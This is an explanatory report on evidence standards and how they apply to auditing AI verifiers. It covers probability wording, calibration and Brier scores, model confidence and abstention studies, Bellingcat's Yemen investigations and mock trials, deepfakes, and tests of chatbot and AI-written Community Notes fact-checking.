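A standard of proof is the threshold that evidence must reach before an inquiry makes a finding. UN commissions of inquiry generally use "reasonable grounds to believe". This is lower than the "beyond reasonable doubt" of a criminal trial, and it suits bodies that can recommend prosecutions but can't convict anyone. The phrase has no agreed percentage, and readers can't use it to distinguish a finding that barely met the standard from one with overwhelming evidence.

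The coalition against ISIS asked whether it was "more likely than not" (a probability above 50%) that its action had caused civilian casualties. In one month its task force, CJTF-OIR, classified 46 reports as "non-credible" because it had too little information to reach that threshold. A report with a 45% chance of being true would fail this test, and so would one that nobody had been able to check.

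CJTF-OIR's *Monthly Civilian Casualty Report* for another month includes two different kinds of result in the same list. Assessors found that the coalition had probably not caused the casualties in a report from Mosul, but they had too little detail about the time and place to judge one from Idlib. Only the Mosul finding is evidence against the claim being assessed. An AI verifier should keep "refuted" and "not enough information" separate for the same reason.

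### Words tied to probabilities

US intelligence agencies work under a directive known as ICD 203, which ties words to numbers. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives analysts two sets of terms and strongly encourages them not to mix the sets:

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
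| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The bands are still wide. "Likely" covers everything from odds of about 1.2 to 1 up to odds of 4 to 1.

ICD 203 also separates likelihood from confidence in the evidence. Suppose two investigators each think it 70% likely that a strike killed civilians. One has a single anonymous post and knows that such strikes often kill civilians. The other has a dozen good pieces of evidence, most of which suggest that civilians died. Both would write "likely", but the first would have low confidence, because one new satellite image could move the estimate to 20% or 95%. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since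 a phrase like "high confidence that it is unlikely" is easy to misread. They should also explain why they are uncertain and what new information would change their judgement.

Confidence levels are the weaker half of the system. According to the National Intelligence University, ICD 203 didn't define them, so analysts and agencies used them inconsistently. Many analysts also avoid the probability scale. One wrote in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written and edited used it, and called it "restrictive and cumbersome". The analyst then wrote that colleagues were "quite unlikely" to use the scale, meaning less than 30% of the time, which doesn't match any of its bands. The problem dates back to at least January 1976, when the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines, according to an article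 published by the CIA.

### Calibration and the Brier score

One advantage of percentages is that people can check them later. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements prove right. If a verifier gives 100 claims a probability of 80% and 80 of them are true, it is well calibrated at that level.

The Brier score measures how far the stated probabilities were from the truth:

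Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Each claim scores (p − y)², where p is the stated probability that the claim is true, and y is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A verifier's score is the average over all claims, and lower is better. Suppose six out of ten claims are true. Verifier A says 90% every time. Each true claim adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each false one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. Verifier B says 60% every time and scores (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24.

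Verifier B is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone decide which claims to believe. Verifier C gives 80% to five claims, of which four are true, and 40% to the other five, of which two are true. It is also perfectly calibrated, and it partly separates true claims from false ones. The table includes the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence.

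| Verifier | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A: always 90% | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| B: always 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| C: 80% or 40% | 0 | 0.20 |

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the real chance that a claim is true is q, the expected score is:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The verifier can't change the second term. The first is zero only when the stated probability p equals q, so exaggerating and hedging both make the expected score worse.

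### How well models' confidence matches their accuracy

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them give a probability with each answer. The questions included spatial puzzles, calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that could be known only by someone who had seen them, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. A human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute for each.

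The last column below, calculated from the accuracy figures, shows the score each verifier would have got if it had always stated its average accuracy as its confidence, as verifier B does.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with a constant probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
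| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The first three gave higher probabilities to their right answers than to their wrong ones, which is what a reader needs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's probabilities were no more useful than giving every answer the same probability, and Flash-Lite's were much worse than that. Someone who guessed at random and gave each guess a 25% probability would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse.

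Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same Brier score because Gemini answered more questions correctly, while Opus had a lower calibration error (0.069 compared with 0.086). The volunteer's calibration error was lower than any model's, at 0.053, but one person can't represent people in general. Newer models have come out, and multiple-choice questions are much simpler than checking a claim against evidence. In GeoVerify, for instance, most false acceptances came with a stated confidence of at least 0.8.

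Small models state their confidence poorly even on simple questions. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. A possible reason, given in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026), is that a model's stated confidence may reflect a communication style it learned in training.

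A model's internal activity may indicate its accuracy better than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity, but their stated confidence was almost unrelated to it. Reading this signal and steering the stated confidence to match it improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. A commercial model's developer could do this, but an outside auditor usually can't.

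### Words or numbers

A model can also express doubt in words, as people usually do. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compared the two in 23 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. To turn hedges into numbers, they asked native speakers of seven languages for a lower and an upper bound on how confident an AI system seemed when it used each hedge.

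On multiple-choice questions, the models' internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten answers to the same question, then hedged wording. Stated percentages, which tended to be multiples of five, came last. This favours hedged wording over percentages, at least for small and medium-sized models. *ConfidenceBench* tested mostly larger models and didn't include hedges, so it can't show whether hedges would have been better calibrated than percentages for those models too.

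Readers disagree about how much confidence a word expresses. The bounds English speakers gave for a hedge were 23 percentage points apart on average. Italian and Hindi speakers heard more confidence in the most doubtful expressions than speakers of the other languages did, while Japanese speakers heard less in the most certain ones. A translated answer may therefore seem more or less certain than the original.

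*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) gives English examples, each scored from 0 to 100 by five people. "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" scored 45 to 65. A sentence that began "I'm positive" scored 85 to 95. A plain statement that a meeting happened in South Carolina scored only 70 to 85, so these readers didn't treat an unhedged statement as certain.

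How probable an expression sounds also depends on the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews experiments in which people read the same expression as a higher probability when the event was common. They also did so when the consequences were severe, after researchers controlled for how common the events were. "The strike may have killed children" could therefore sound more probable than "the strike may have broken windows", even if the investigator meant the same by "may" both times. Putting the percentage beside the word would avoid most of this difference.

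### Declining to answer

Sometimes a verifier should give no verdict. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on questions about Arctic science, then tested them again with the right answer replaced by another wrong one. A model that abstained for good reasons should have abstained far more often the second time.

When the right answer was present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained 36% to 49% of the time, and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. Removing the right answer raised these rates by only 5 percentage points on average, and by 11 at most. Astra would therefore have abstained at most 74% of the time when the answer was missing, which is less than 1.2 times its rate when the answer was present. An abstention from Terra would be strong evidence that the answer was missing, but Terra still chose a wrong answer at least 89%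 of the time when there was no right one.

Older models had the same problem with medical questions. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the right answer and let the models choose "insufficient information" instead. GPT-4o chose that option most often, in 38% of cases.

Models are better at noticing that something is missing than that a request is ambiguous. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six vision-language models on pictures paired with instructions that a robot shouldn't simply carry out. The models abstained 41% of the time when the object wasn't there, but under 3% when the instruction could refer to more than one object. A verifier could make the same mistake with a claim about "the market" in a town with two markets.

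More reasoning doesn't necessarily help. Higher reasoning effort made the GPT-5.4 models abstain less in that test. In *ConfidenceBench*, however, GPT-5 had a better Brier score at standard or high effort than at low effort. An operator who wants both good probabilities and sensible refusals has to test for each separately.

### Three labels for a verdict

One proposal is that an AI verifier should report the probability, the kind of evidence and the precision separately. For a photograph from an invented town, the answer might be:

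- **Probability:** 85% that it was taken within 25 km of Alder, and 40% that it was taken within 1 km.
- **Evidence:** the outline of the hills matches the map. The caption names Alder but comes from an anonymous account. No building has been matched.
- **Precision:** nearest town.

To check the stated probabilities, an auditor needs a large set of claims already known to be true or false. If claims rated 90% turn out to be true 70% of the time, the operator can report 70% instead in future, as long as new claims resemble the old ones. The auditor needs only a single answer to check the description of the evidence, and does so by opening the saved items. To check precision, the auditor measures how often the true location falls within the stated distance.

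A claim becomes more probable as it becomes vaguer. Calling a location "60% likely" therefore means little without a distance, so each probability should come with one. Bellingcat, for example, gave its October results for both 1 km and 25 km.

The main objection is that readers will ignore or misread the labels. Readers do misread hedges, and many intelligence analysts don't use their own scale. Even specialists can overlook a precise location. According to Responsible Statecraft (2022), the coalition asked Airwars in which of three Mosul neighbourhoods a strike had reportedly killed up to 22 civilians. Airwars replied with the exact time and coordinates of a strike in Ma'moon. The coalition still closed the case as "non-credible" because it had made no strikes in Mushayrifa, one of the other two neighbourhoods.

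But some readers do use such labels. *Applying Computational Engineering Modelling to Analyse the Social Impact of Conflict* (2025) used events in Nigeria from ACLED, another conflict database, which grades the precision of locations from 1 (most precise) to 3. The study needed accurate positions, so it kept only the 1,307 of 2,050 events graded 1. This is only one case, and a researcher filtering a database is more likely to check a precision code than someone reading a chatbot's answer. None of these studies tested the three labels on ordinary readers.

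A verifier can reduce the damage from lost labels by putting the most important limits into the claim itself. "Within about 25 km of Alder" still shows how precise the location is when somebody copies it without the labels, whereas coordinates with six decimal places don't. "The coalition admitted the strike" is safer than "confirmed" because readers can see what the evidence is without knowing the scale.

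## How well the standards work for human investigators

The evidence that the investigators' rules make findings more accurate is mostly indirect. None of the tests described here made the simplest comparison, which would be to give two groups the same videos, with known answers, and have only one group follow the rules. The tests looked at whether investigators could keep to the rules, whether a judge and jurors accepted the results, and how background information biases experts.

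### The Yemen hackathon

Bellingcat and GLAN first tried out their method in London in January 2019. *Bellingcat's Yemen Project* (Waters, 2022) describes how more than 40 journalists, technologists and lawyers spent one day training and three days investigating 100 alleged air strikes by the Saudi-led coalition. They had meant to finish a full report on each strike but ran out of time, and their drafts varied widely in length and detail. Bellingcat then introduced a fixed template and had a second author check each report's conclusions. It published 21 reports, the last in January 2020.

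Some participants forgot to use the recording software or didn't know how to, and a minority of websites didn't work with it. Yemeni journalists were due to join by video link, but the technology failed, so the teams had little local knowledge.

The best evidence of the investigators' accuracy is that they corrected earlier reports, several of which had put a strike at slightly the wrong place or time, even when teams had investigated on the ground. On 7 May 2018, for example, news outlets reported that the coalition had bombed the Presidential Palace in Sana'a, but satellite images showed no new damage there. The investigators matched buildings in residents' photographs to a satellite image and found that the bombs had hit an office building elsewhere in the city. Users of the mapping site Wikimapia had linked that building to the presidency since before the war.

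These corrections show that the method can catch mistakes. Waters doesn't say how many corrections there were, and nobody had a list of right answers to check the 21 reports against.

### A video before a judge

The second test was a mock hearing on 19 February 2021 about whether an English criminal court would admit a video of the same 7 May strike. According to *Putting Principles into Practice*, by Minogue, Allen and colleagues, the video, judge and barristers were real, but the defendant, a Saudi pilot, was fictional. Nick Waters of Bellingcat played the independent expert.

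The video was a copy that joined two separate clips, nobody knew who had filmed or uploaded it, and Twitter had stripped its metadata. Despite these weaknesses, it could be used to contradict the pilot, who said he had struck at 07:00, when no civilians were around. In footage of the strike, a man's shadow was 0.43 times his height, which fits the prosecution's time of about 10:30. At 07:00 it would have been about three times his height.

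Judge Joanna Korner admitted the video on 16 March. She acknowledged that the uploader might have cut out soldiers, but found that other evidence made up for the video's weaknesses. She excluded what people said in the video because it was more likely to prejudice a jury than to prove anything. She also accepted the expert, who met every criterion except peer review.

The prosecution used the video only to show the time, the damage, the presence of civilians and the clear sky. It didn't claim that no soldiers were nearby, so possible cuts in the video mattered much less.

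The hearing was an easier test than a real trial might be. The organisers invented a confession by the pilot and a doctor who treated the wounded, because a court would be unlikely to admit such a video without other evidence of the event. They left out the chain of custody for lack of time. They also had no fake video for comparison, so the hearing couldn't show whether the judge would have rejected one.

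One misunderstanding came from the expert's wording. He said he had checked the file for manipulation, and the lawyers took this to mean he had done a forensic analysis. He had only checked that Bellingcat's file was identical to the one online.

### The same strike before jurors

Yvonne McDermott Rees of Swansea University led the third test as part of TRUE, a project on trust in evidence that ordinary people record. Swansea University's *TRUE project holds landmark mock trial to test jurors' trust* describes the mock trial, held in London on 23 September 2023 before Sir Howard Morrison, a former International Criminal Court judge. Waters again gave expert evidence. This time the defence said the pilot had carried out a single strike, on the Presidential Palace shortly after 07:00. The researchers filmed the trial, showed it to mock jurors and analysed the language of their deliberations.

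*Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, by Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht, reports that the jurors generally accepted the video as authentic because they trusted the expert. The jurors spent little time on whether someone had faked it, and mainly discussed whether the evidence proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But they were uneasy about relying on a video whose maker couldn't testify.

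The jurors trusted the expert, but the trial didn't test whether they would have trusted an equally confident expert who was wrong. If they would have, their acceptance of the video is weak evidence that it was genuine.

Bellingcat and GLAN had meanwhile set up a joint unit to apply the method in Ukraine. According to their own account, *The Justice & Accountability Unit*, the unit gave Ukraine's Prosecutor General data on more than 240 incidents related to the destruction of the Nova Kakhovka dam. Prosecutors issued arrest warrants for three suspects in a case to which the unit had contributed information, but a warrant is not a finding at trial. The unit closed in July 2025.

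### Decisions in real courts

Real trials have tested similar evidence, though seldom in depth. *New evidence, new challenges* (McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen, 2026) reviews the ICC's record and draws on interviews with 12 of its current and former judges. In 2017 the ICC issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Al Werfalli, based largely on online videos of killings, but he died before he could appear. Al Mahdi, accused of destroying cultural property in Mali, pleaded guilty. No defence lawyer challenged the videos at trial in either case.

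The defence did challenge some videos in the *Al Hassan* case, also about Mali. In 2024 the judges relied on them anyway and gave four reasons:

- a witness recognised the places in some of the videos;
- a geolocation expert independently named the same likely places;
- another expert used the metadata to show when the files had last changed;
- other videos, already authenticated, showed similar scenes.

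These reasons closely resemble the investigators' own rules on location, date and corroboration.

In 2025 the judges in *Yekatom and Ngaïssona* refused to attribute Facebook messages to an account's owner without further proof that the owner had sent them. The Protocol draws the same distinction between an account and the person behind it. Also in 2025, the judges in *Abd-Al-Rahman* declined to rely on a Facebook expert because lawyers hadn't properly introduced the material they put to him.

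In *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, Russia objected to a photograph that existed in two versions. The European Court of Human Rights accepted an explanation for the two versions and held that pointing to "potential" fakery fell well short of showing that anyone had fabricated the picture.

These rulings show what persuades judges, but they don't measure accuracy, because courts have no known correct answers to check against either. They also leave much unexplained, because the ICC usually lets the parties submit evidence freely and weighs it only in the final judgment, where a single video may get only a footnote.

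### How much experts disagree

Experiments in forensic science provide better evidence for one rule, that investigators should look at an item before they learn what it is supposed to show. Sunde and Dror (2021), in *A hierarchy of expert performance (HEP) applied to digital forensics*, gave 53 examiners from eight countries the same evidence file, with 11 traces to find, but different background information about the case. Examiners whose information suggested innocence found the fewest traces, as The Justice Gap reports, while those whose information suggested guilt found more.

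The background thus affected what examiners noticed, even before they began to interpret the evidence. Bastian reports in *New Study Reveals Digital Forensic Examiners Inclined to Biasability* that examiners also often disagreed with one another in their observations and conclusions. This supports peer review, since a second examiner may notice something the first missed. Kukucka and Kassin found that knowing about a confession also influenced how people compared handwriting.

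Neither experiment involved working out where a video was filmed, and matching several distinctive buildings leaves less room for bias than interpreting a vague trace on a hard drive. Minogue and colleagues make this point about cities, but warn that investigators may overlook small mismatches in the countryside, where they have only tracks, trees and hills to compare.

Measured error rates for human geolocation come mostly from guessing tasks. In *An Analysis of Human-centered Geolocation* (2017), survey participants tried to place photographs of people in one of 12 locations. Their average accuracy was about 12%, barely better than the 8% expected by chance, and 21% in an extended survey. The expert GeoGuessr players in GeoRC named the right country more than 90% of the time. These figures don't measure how often a geolocation is wrong after an investigator has compared the site with satellite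 images and a colleague has checked the result. An auditor would need that error rate to compare an AI verifier with professional investigators.

### Three cases and the rules they broke

On 17 October 2023 an explosion hit the al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can't Trust Our Eyes* (2026) reports that the New York Times, CNN and others first cited Gaza's health ministry, which blamed an Israeli strike. That broke the rule on weighing a source's interests, because the ministry was part of the Hamas-run administration, a party to the war. Several visual investigation teams then published conflicting findings, some of them inaccurate, and corrections and editors' notes followed. The bystanders' videos showed the fire but not who caused it, so the teams should have separated what the footage showed from their own judgement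 about responsibility.

In another case, cited by Minogue and colleagues, people accepted a staged video as real. The first copy came from a new account with no earlier posts. Basic source analysis would have given them reason to doubt the video, though an empty account doesn't prove that a video is staged.

The third case is more debatable. In 2017 Bellingcat located an execution site and noted what appeared to be blood stains in a satellite image. In PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists*, the reporter Gisela Pérez de Acha argues that journalists should treat such a finding as a lead and look for a witness or someone who had tested the stains. She doesn't claim that the stains weren't blood. Bellingcat's wording was cautious, but a satellite image can't identify blood, so the relevant rule is corroboration.

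In all three cases, the conclusions went further than the evidence. An investigator could have placed the pictures correctly in each case and still made the mistake.

### Coverage, amateurs and deadlines

Critics object that open-source evidence covers victims unevenly. One ICC judge contrasted Ukraine, where almost everyone has a smartphone, with Sudan, where many people lack electricity. Bystanders rarely film sexual violence or torture in detention, and the perpetrators who appear on camera tend to be low-ranking. The judge suggested adjusting expectations to each conflict. That would stop courts from treating a lack of video as a sign that nothing happened, but investigators would still need to interview victims about events that nobody recorded.

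Selection can add to the problem. Another judge imagined an organisation that receives 15,000 videos and passes 1,000 to the prosecutor. The defence would want to see the rest, and might not have the staff to watch them.

A second criticism is that open-source investigation is amateur work. At the mock hearing, the defence argued that a skill anyone can pick up online is no basis for expert evidence. Korner answered that the jurors could have gained the same experience but hadn't. She was satisfied that the witness was no "enthusiastic amateur", partly because he was clear about what his methods couldn't establish. Bellingcat agrees that anyone can learn the skill and considers this a strength, because readers can check its work. In *OSINT Research Studios* (2024), novices trained by experts felt confident about their new skills, but we can't infer their error rate from their confidence.

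Journalists raise a third objection, that the Berkeley Protocol is too slow for them. Pérez de Acha, who helped teach open-source reporting at Berkeley, calls a court-grade chain of custody unreasonable for a reporter on deadline and says demanding one produces "compliance theater". The hackathon's results support her point about how much work such methods take, since even a method designed to be "light touch" produced 21 reports instead of 100.

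She would still keep the checks. A reverse image search takes about thirty seconds, and comparing landmarks takes a few minutes more. This seems sensible, because the full paperwork can wait, but if a newsroom publishes a video before working out where it comes from, the correction may reach far fewer people than the error did.

### What synthetic images change

When Waters described the Yemen project in 2022, wholly fabricated videos were rare. Most false footage was real footage of something else, so working out where and when it was filmed exposed it. Image generators have weakened that check because they can add an explosion to a genuine photograph of a street. The buildings will still match the map, so confirming the location no longer shows that the event occurred.

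After the Beirut port explosion in 2020, people shared genuine footage to which someone had added a missile. Geolocation would have confirmed that the footage showed the port, but it wouldn't have detected the edit. Investigators exposed the fake because the blast didn't fit any conventional weapon and a frame-by-frame check showed that the missile was clip art.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of genuine videos match their claimed street, and that 1% of false ones do when they are all recycled from elsewhere. A match has a likelihood ratio of 95, which raises a 20% chance that the claim is true to 96%. Now suppose that a fifth of the false videos are generated from pictures of the right street and match as often as genuine ones:

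share of false videos that match = 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.198

The ratio falls to 0.95 / 0.198, or about 4.8, so the same match raises the probability to only 55%. A mismatch still lowers the probability almost as much as before.

The six grounds on which Korner accepted the video in 2021 would also need another look today:

| Ground for accepting the video | Effect of image generators |
|---|---|
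| The expert confirmed the place and time | A fake based on a real photograph can match both |
| Other posts reported the attack | One person can generate several pictures of it |
| The video went online too soon for a sophisticated fake | A fake may now take minutes |
| The video showed heavy damage | A program can add damage |
| A doctor had treated casualties | None |
| The pilot admitted taking part in an attack | None |

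The last two are unaffected because they don't depend on pictures. Videos from several positions are still useful, since a forger would have to keep every object consistent between them.

Looking more closely is not a reliable way to detect fakes. Jenkins and colleagues report that people are bad at recognising deepfakes (images, video or audio made or altered with AI) and overconfident in their ability to do so. Feedback didn't improve participants' accuracy, but made them more inclined to call later videos fake. Labels don't fully solve the problem either. In the *Seeing is Believing* experiments, most participants relied on a deepfake confession when judging someone's guilt, even after an explicit warning that it was fake.

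The opposite danger is that people dismiss real footage as fake, which lawyers call the liar's dividend. A defendant in a trial over the attack on the US Capitol tried this and failed, as did Tesla's lawyers with a recording of Elon Musk. Most of the ICC judges had heard of deepfakes, but they didn't expect a genuine video to be excluded just because someone alleged it was fake, and one said that the test is reasonable doubt, not all doubt.

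### How investigators are adapting in 2026

Some newsrooms now explain more of how they reach their conclusions. The visual investigations team at the New York Times does this within the story itself, and sometimes in a separate methods section or social media thread. These explanations also attract people who know more about the event. Malachy Browne, who co-founded the team, told the Reuters Institute that verifying pictures and sound will become "extremely challenging". Using the bombing of a school in Iran as an example, he said that investigators first establish whether the event happened, and then who did it.

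Investigators look for evidence beyond the picture itself. At Minab, the satellite images of strike damage were still good evidence after one picture of the graves turned out to be fake. Even a genuine picture of the graves wouldn't have established who was responsible. Pérez de Acha advises looking for witnesses, documents and physical traces as well, but that advice is hard to follow when nobody can reach the site.

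Another approach is to record a picture's origin when someone takes it. C2PA, a technical standard, attaches information about a file's origin that software can check for later changes. Starling Lab (2025) describes the first test of C2PA data in a court-like setting, a July 2025 training session where British barristers questioned an expert about the data in a fictional Yemen case.

Such data can be evidence that a picture is genuine, but as with other metadata, its absence proves little. Phones with the technology built in are also likely to cost more. McDermott and colleagues expect ordinary phone cameras to record most of the important evidence for many years.

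## Auditing an AI system's answers by these standards

Fact-checkers have been testing chatbots on rumours as they spread, and the social network X now displays correction notes written by AI systems. Both suggest how AI fact-checking performs in daily use and what an auditor would have to check.

### Chatbots before and after a published fact-check

In February 2026, reporters at Full Fact began drafting neutral questions about claims they were checking. They put each question to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models just before publishing their article, and again afterwards. Of the 39 major errors they listed, 33 were from before publication and 6 from after. Many entries cover several models, so there were more than 39 wrong answers.

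Of the 33 early errors, 27 concerned a picture or video. In 14 of these, a model treated edited or AI-generated material as real, and in 10 it linked genuine material to the wrong place, date or event. For example, ChatGPT described a video of a fire near Glasgow Central station as footage of a residential building on Corkidi Street in Tel Aviv, first posted by the Israeli outlet N12 on 26 October 2024. The answer included a source, a date and a street, as a good investigator's would, but all three were wrong. Anyone could have found the mistake by comparing the buildings in the video with street-level imagery of Corkidi Street.

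Some answers improved once Full Fact's articles were online. For example, every model that had been wrong about the fake Ryanair picture now identified it correctly. But two Gemini models still described a fake Artemis II image of Earth as real. Grok's new answer retracted a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but incorrectly stated that he wasn't the mayor.

A model that finds a published fact-check and repeats it is useful to readers, but its answer is weak evidence of whether it could have checked the claim itself. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes tests that fit this pattern. Models relying on memory did poorly, and extra reasoning barely improved their results, but access to well-chosen evidence helped.

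Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website debunked the same claims when the company retried them. But by then Gemini could have found Full Fact's articles. OpenAI objected that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. This is a fair objection if the test is meant to measure how well the models judge images and videos, but a model that can't open a file should state that in its answer.

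### AI-written notes on X

Volunteers in X's Community Notes programme write short notes with sources to add context to misleading posts. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes, though people still rate them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's own AI writer. In June 2026, the AI writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, while using only 22% of the ratings.

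The system first picks posts that seem likely to earn a helpful note. Two versions of Grok then search the web and X, and either draft a note or decline. Other models filter the drafts. One filter, which resembles the investigators' rule on provenance, requires any note that describes a picture as out of context to cite a page containing exactly the same picture. After submission, another model deletes notes that seem likely to fail, based on their early ratings. Over four weeks, the system drafted about 240,000 notes and submitted about 40,000, of which about 3,600 were rated helpful.

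The company tuned the system to earn helpful ratings and didn't test whether its notes were accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but that study covered a single subject and predates the AI writers. Raters of all political views can also share a mistaken belief.

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all gave the AI notes higher ratings on average. The advantage was small or absent for posts about AI-generated content, which caused many of the errors on Full Fact's list.

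X displayed 13% of these AI notes and 18% of the human ones, mainly because the human notes usually came first and collected more ratings. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found the opposite across the whole platform, where X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. But AI writers can write only about posts that X selects using signals from its users, such as requests for a note, whereas people can write about any post. The difference may therefore reflect the choice of posts as much as the quality of the notes.

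The AI accounts were public, but it also took time to learn who ran them. Earlier in 2026, the news site Indicator wrote that power over the notes was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". In October, DiResta (2026) reported in *Briefing* that X itself ran the six accounts that had written over 90% of AI notes in September and 55% of all notes rated helpful.

### The stages that automated systems leave out

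Automated systems mostly lack two stages of professional fact-checking: scoping a claim and correcting a published verdict. Kekatos and colleagues reviewed 121 works and found no formal specification of either stage. Their search wasn't exhaustive and ended on 31 August 2026, so such specifications may exist.

Scoping means putting a claim into a form that someone can check. Some software already replaces "it" or "the company" with a name, but checking a claim like "unemployment is falling" also requires knowing the country, the period and the measure. Because statistical offices revise their figures, a checker also has to know which release to use.

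Once a claim has a precise scope, a program can sometimes settle it by calculation. VeriFin, one of the systems in the review, translates financial claims into formulas and tests them against filed accounts. It accepted none of 600 false claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. But if a model translates a claim into the wrong formula, the program can correctly prove a different claim, so an auditor has to compare the scoped version with the original wording.

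Correction means reopening a published verdict when the evidence changes. X partly does this. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) reports that since February 2026, Grok has drafted some notes and revised them in response to ratings and suggestions. X's own writer also tries again after one hour and three hours if a note hasn't yet been rated helpful. These revisions depend mostly on ratings, but a note may need correcting long after people have stopped rating it.

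If a verifier saves copies of the pages behind each verdict, then when a page is corrected or withdrawn, the verifier's operator can find every verdict that relied on it. Giving each verdict an expiry date would also stop a program that matches new claims with old checks from reusing outdated verdicts.

### The fact-checkers' code

Professional fact-checkers have their own code, run by the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN). Full Fact's *International networks*, FactCheckNI's *Code of Principles* and Tech4Peace's *International Fact Checking Network* reproduce parts of the code. The table summarises its five commitments and what each might mean for an AI verifier.

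| Commitment | What fact-checkers promise | Equivalent for an AI verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | To use the same standard and process for every check | Similar error rates for claims from opposing sides |
| Sources | To let readers verify the findings themselves | Saved pages, with the passage that settled the question |
| Funding and organisation | To disclose funders and keep them from influencing conclusions | A named operator and its interests in the result |
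| Methodology | To explain how they select, research, write, publish and correct checks | Published prompts, model versions and rules |
| Corrections | To correct openly and try to ensure that readers see it | A public list of withdrawn verdicts |

Kekatos and colleagues classify four of the code's five principles as governing how fact-checkers work and the fifth, the commitment on funding, as governing the organisation. None sets a maximum error rate. Full Fact, which helped develop the code in 2016, wrote that year that the principles were intentionally broad because fact-checkers work under very different political conditions.

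A signatory can follow the whole code and still reach a wrong verdict, but readers will have what they need to find the mistake. This is reasonable for an organisation that publishes a limited number of signed articles. A chatbot answers far more questions than its readers will check, so its operator also needs to measure how often it is wrong. Chatbots can't sign the code in any case, because IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* limits signatories to legally registered organisations set up for fact-checking.

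### A worked audit

Suppose an AI assistant gives this answer about the market strike in Yemen: "At about noon on 15 March 2016, the Saudi-led coalition dropped two bombs on the al-Khamis market. The strike killed 120 civilians."

The auditor first saves the answer, the model's version and its search log. They split the two sentences into seven claims and check that the split hasn't added or lost anything. A colleague who hasn't read the answer then works out the place and time from the footage. Bellingcat and others gathered the evidence below about the real strike.

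| Claim | Source, place and time | Independent support | Grade | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs hit the al-Khamis market | Video from the Houthi media centre; exact site, from two buildings and a row of stalls | Satellite image from 3 March; coalition's admission | Supported | The video has cuts |
| It happened on 15 March 2016 | Video posted that day | Both warring parties accept the date | Supported | None that matters |
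| It happened at about noon | Al Masirah's tweet, sent at 11:33 local time | Short shadows suggest the middle of the day | At least 27 minutes too late | Exact time unknown |
| The coalition did it | The coalition's own statement about this strike | The Houthis, its enemy, also blame it | Admitted | Target disputed |
| There were two bombs | Damage visible at the site | Accounts gathered there by the UN and Human Rights Watch | Likely | Only one clear crater in the footage |
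| 120 people died | No source given; published tolls for this strike run from 100 to 131 | Unknown, since the tolls may share sources | Too precise | Origin of the figure |
| All the dead were civilians | No source given for the people killed at the site that day | One witness mentioned about ten fighters, but nobody else confirmed this | Unresolved | Whether any fighters died |

The auditor can now suggest a better answer: "The Saudi-led coalition bombed the al-Khamis market on 15 March 2016, before 11:33 local time, probably with two bombs. Reported death tolls range from 100 to 131. It is unclear whether any of the dead were fighters."

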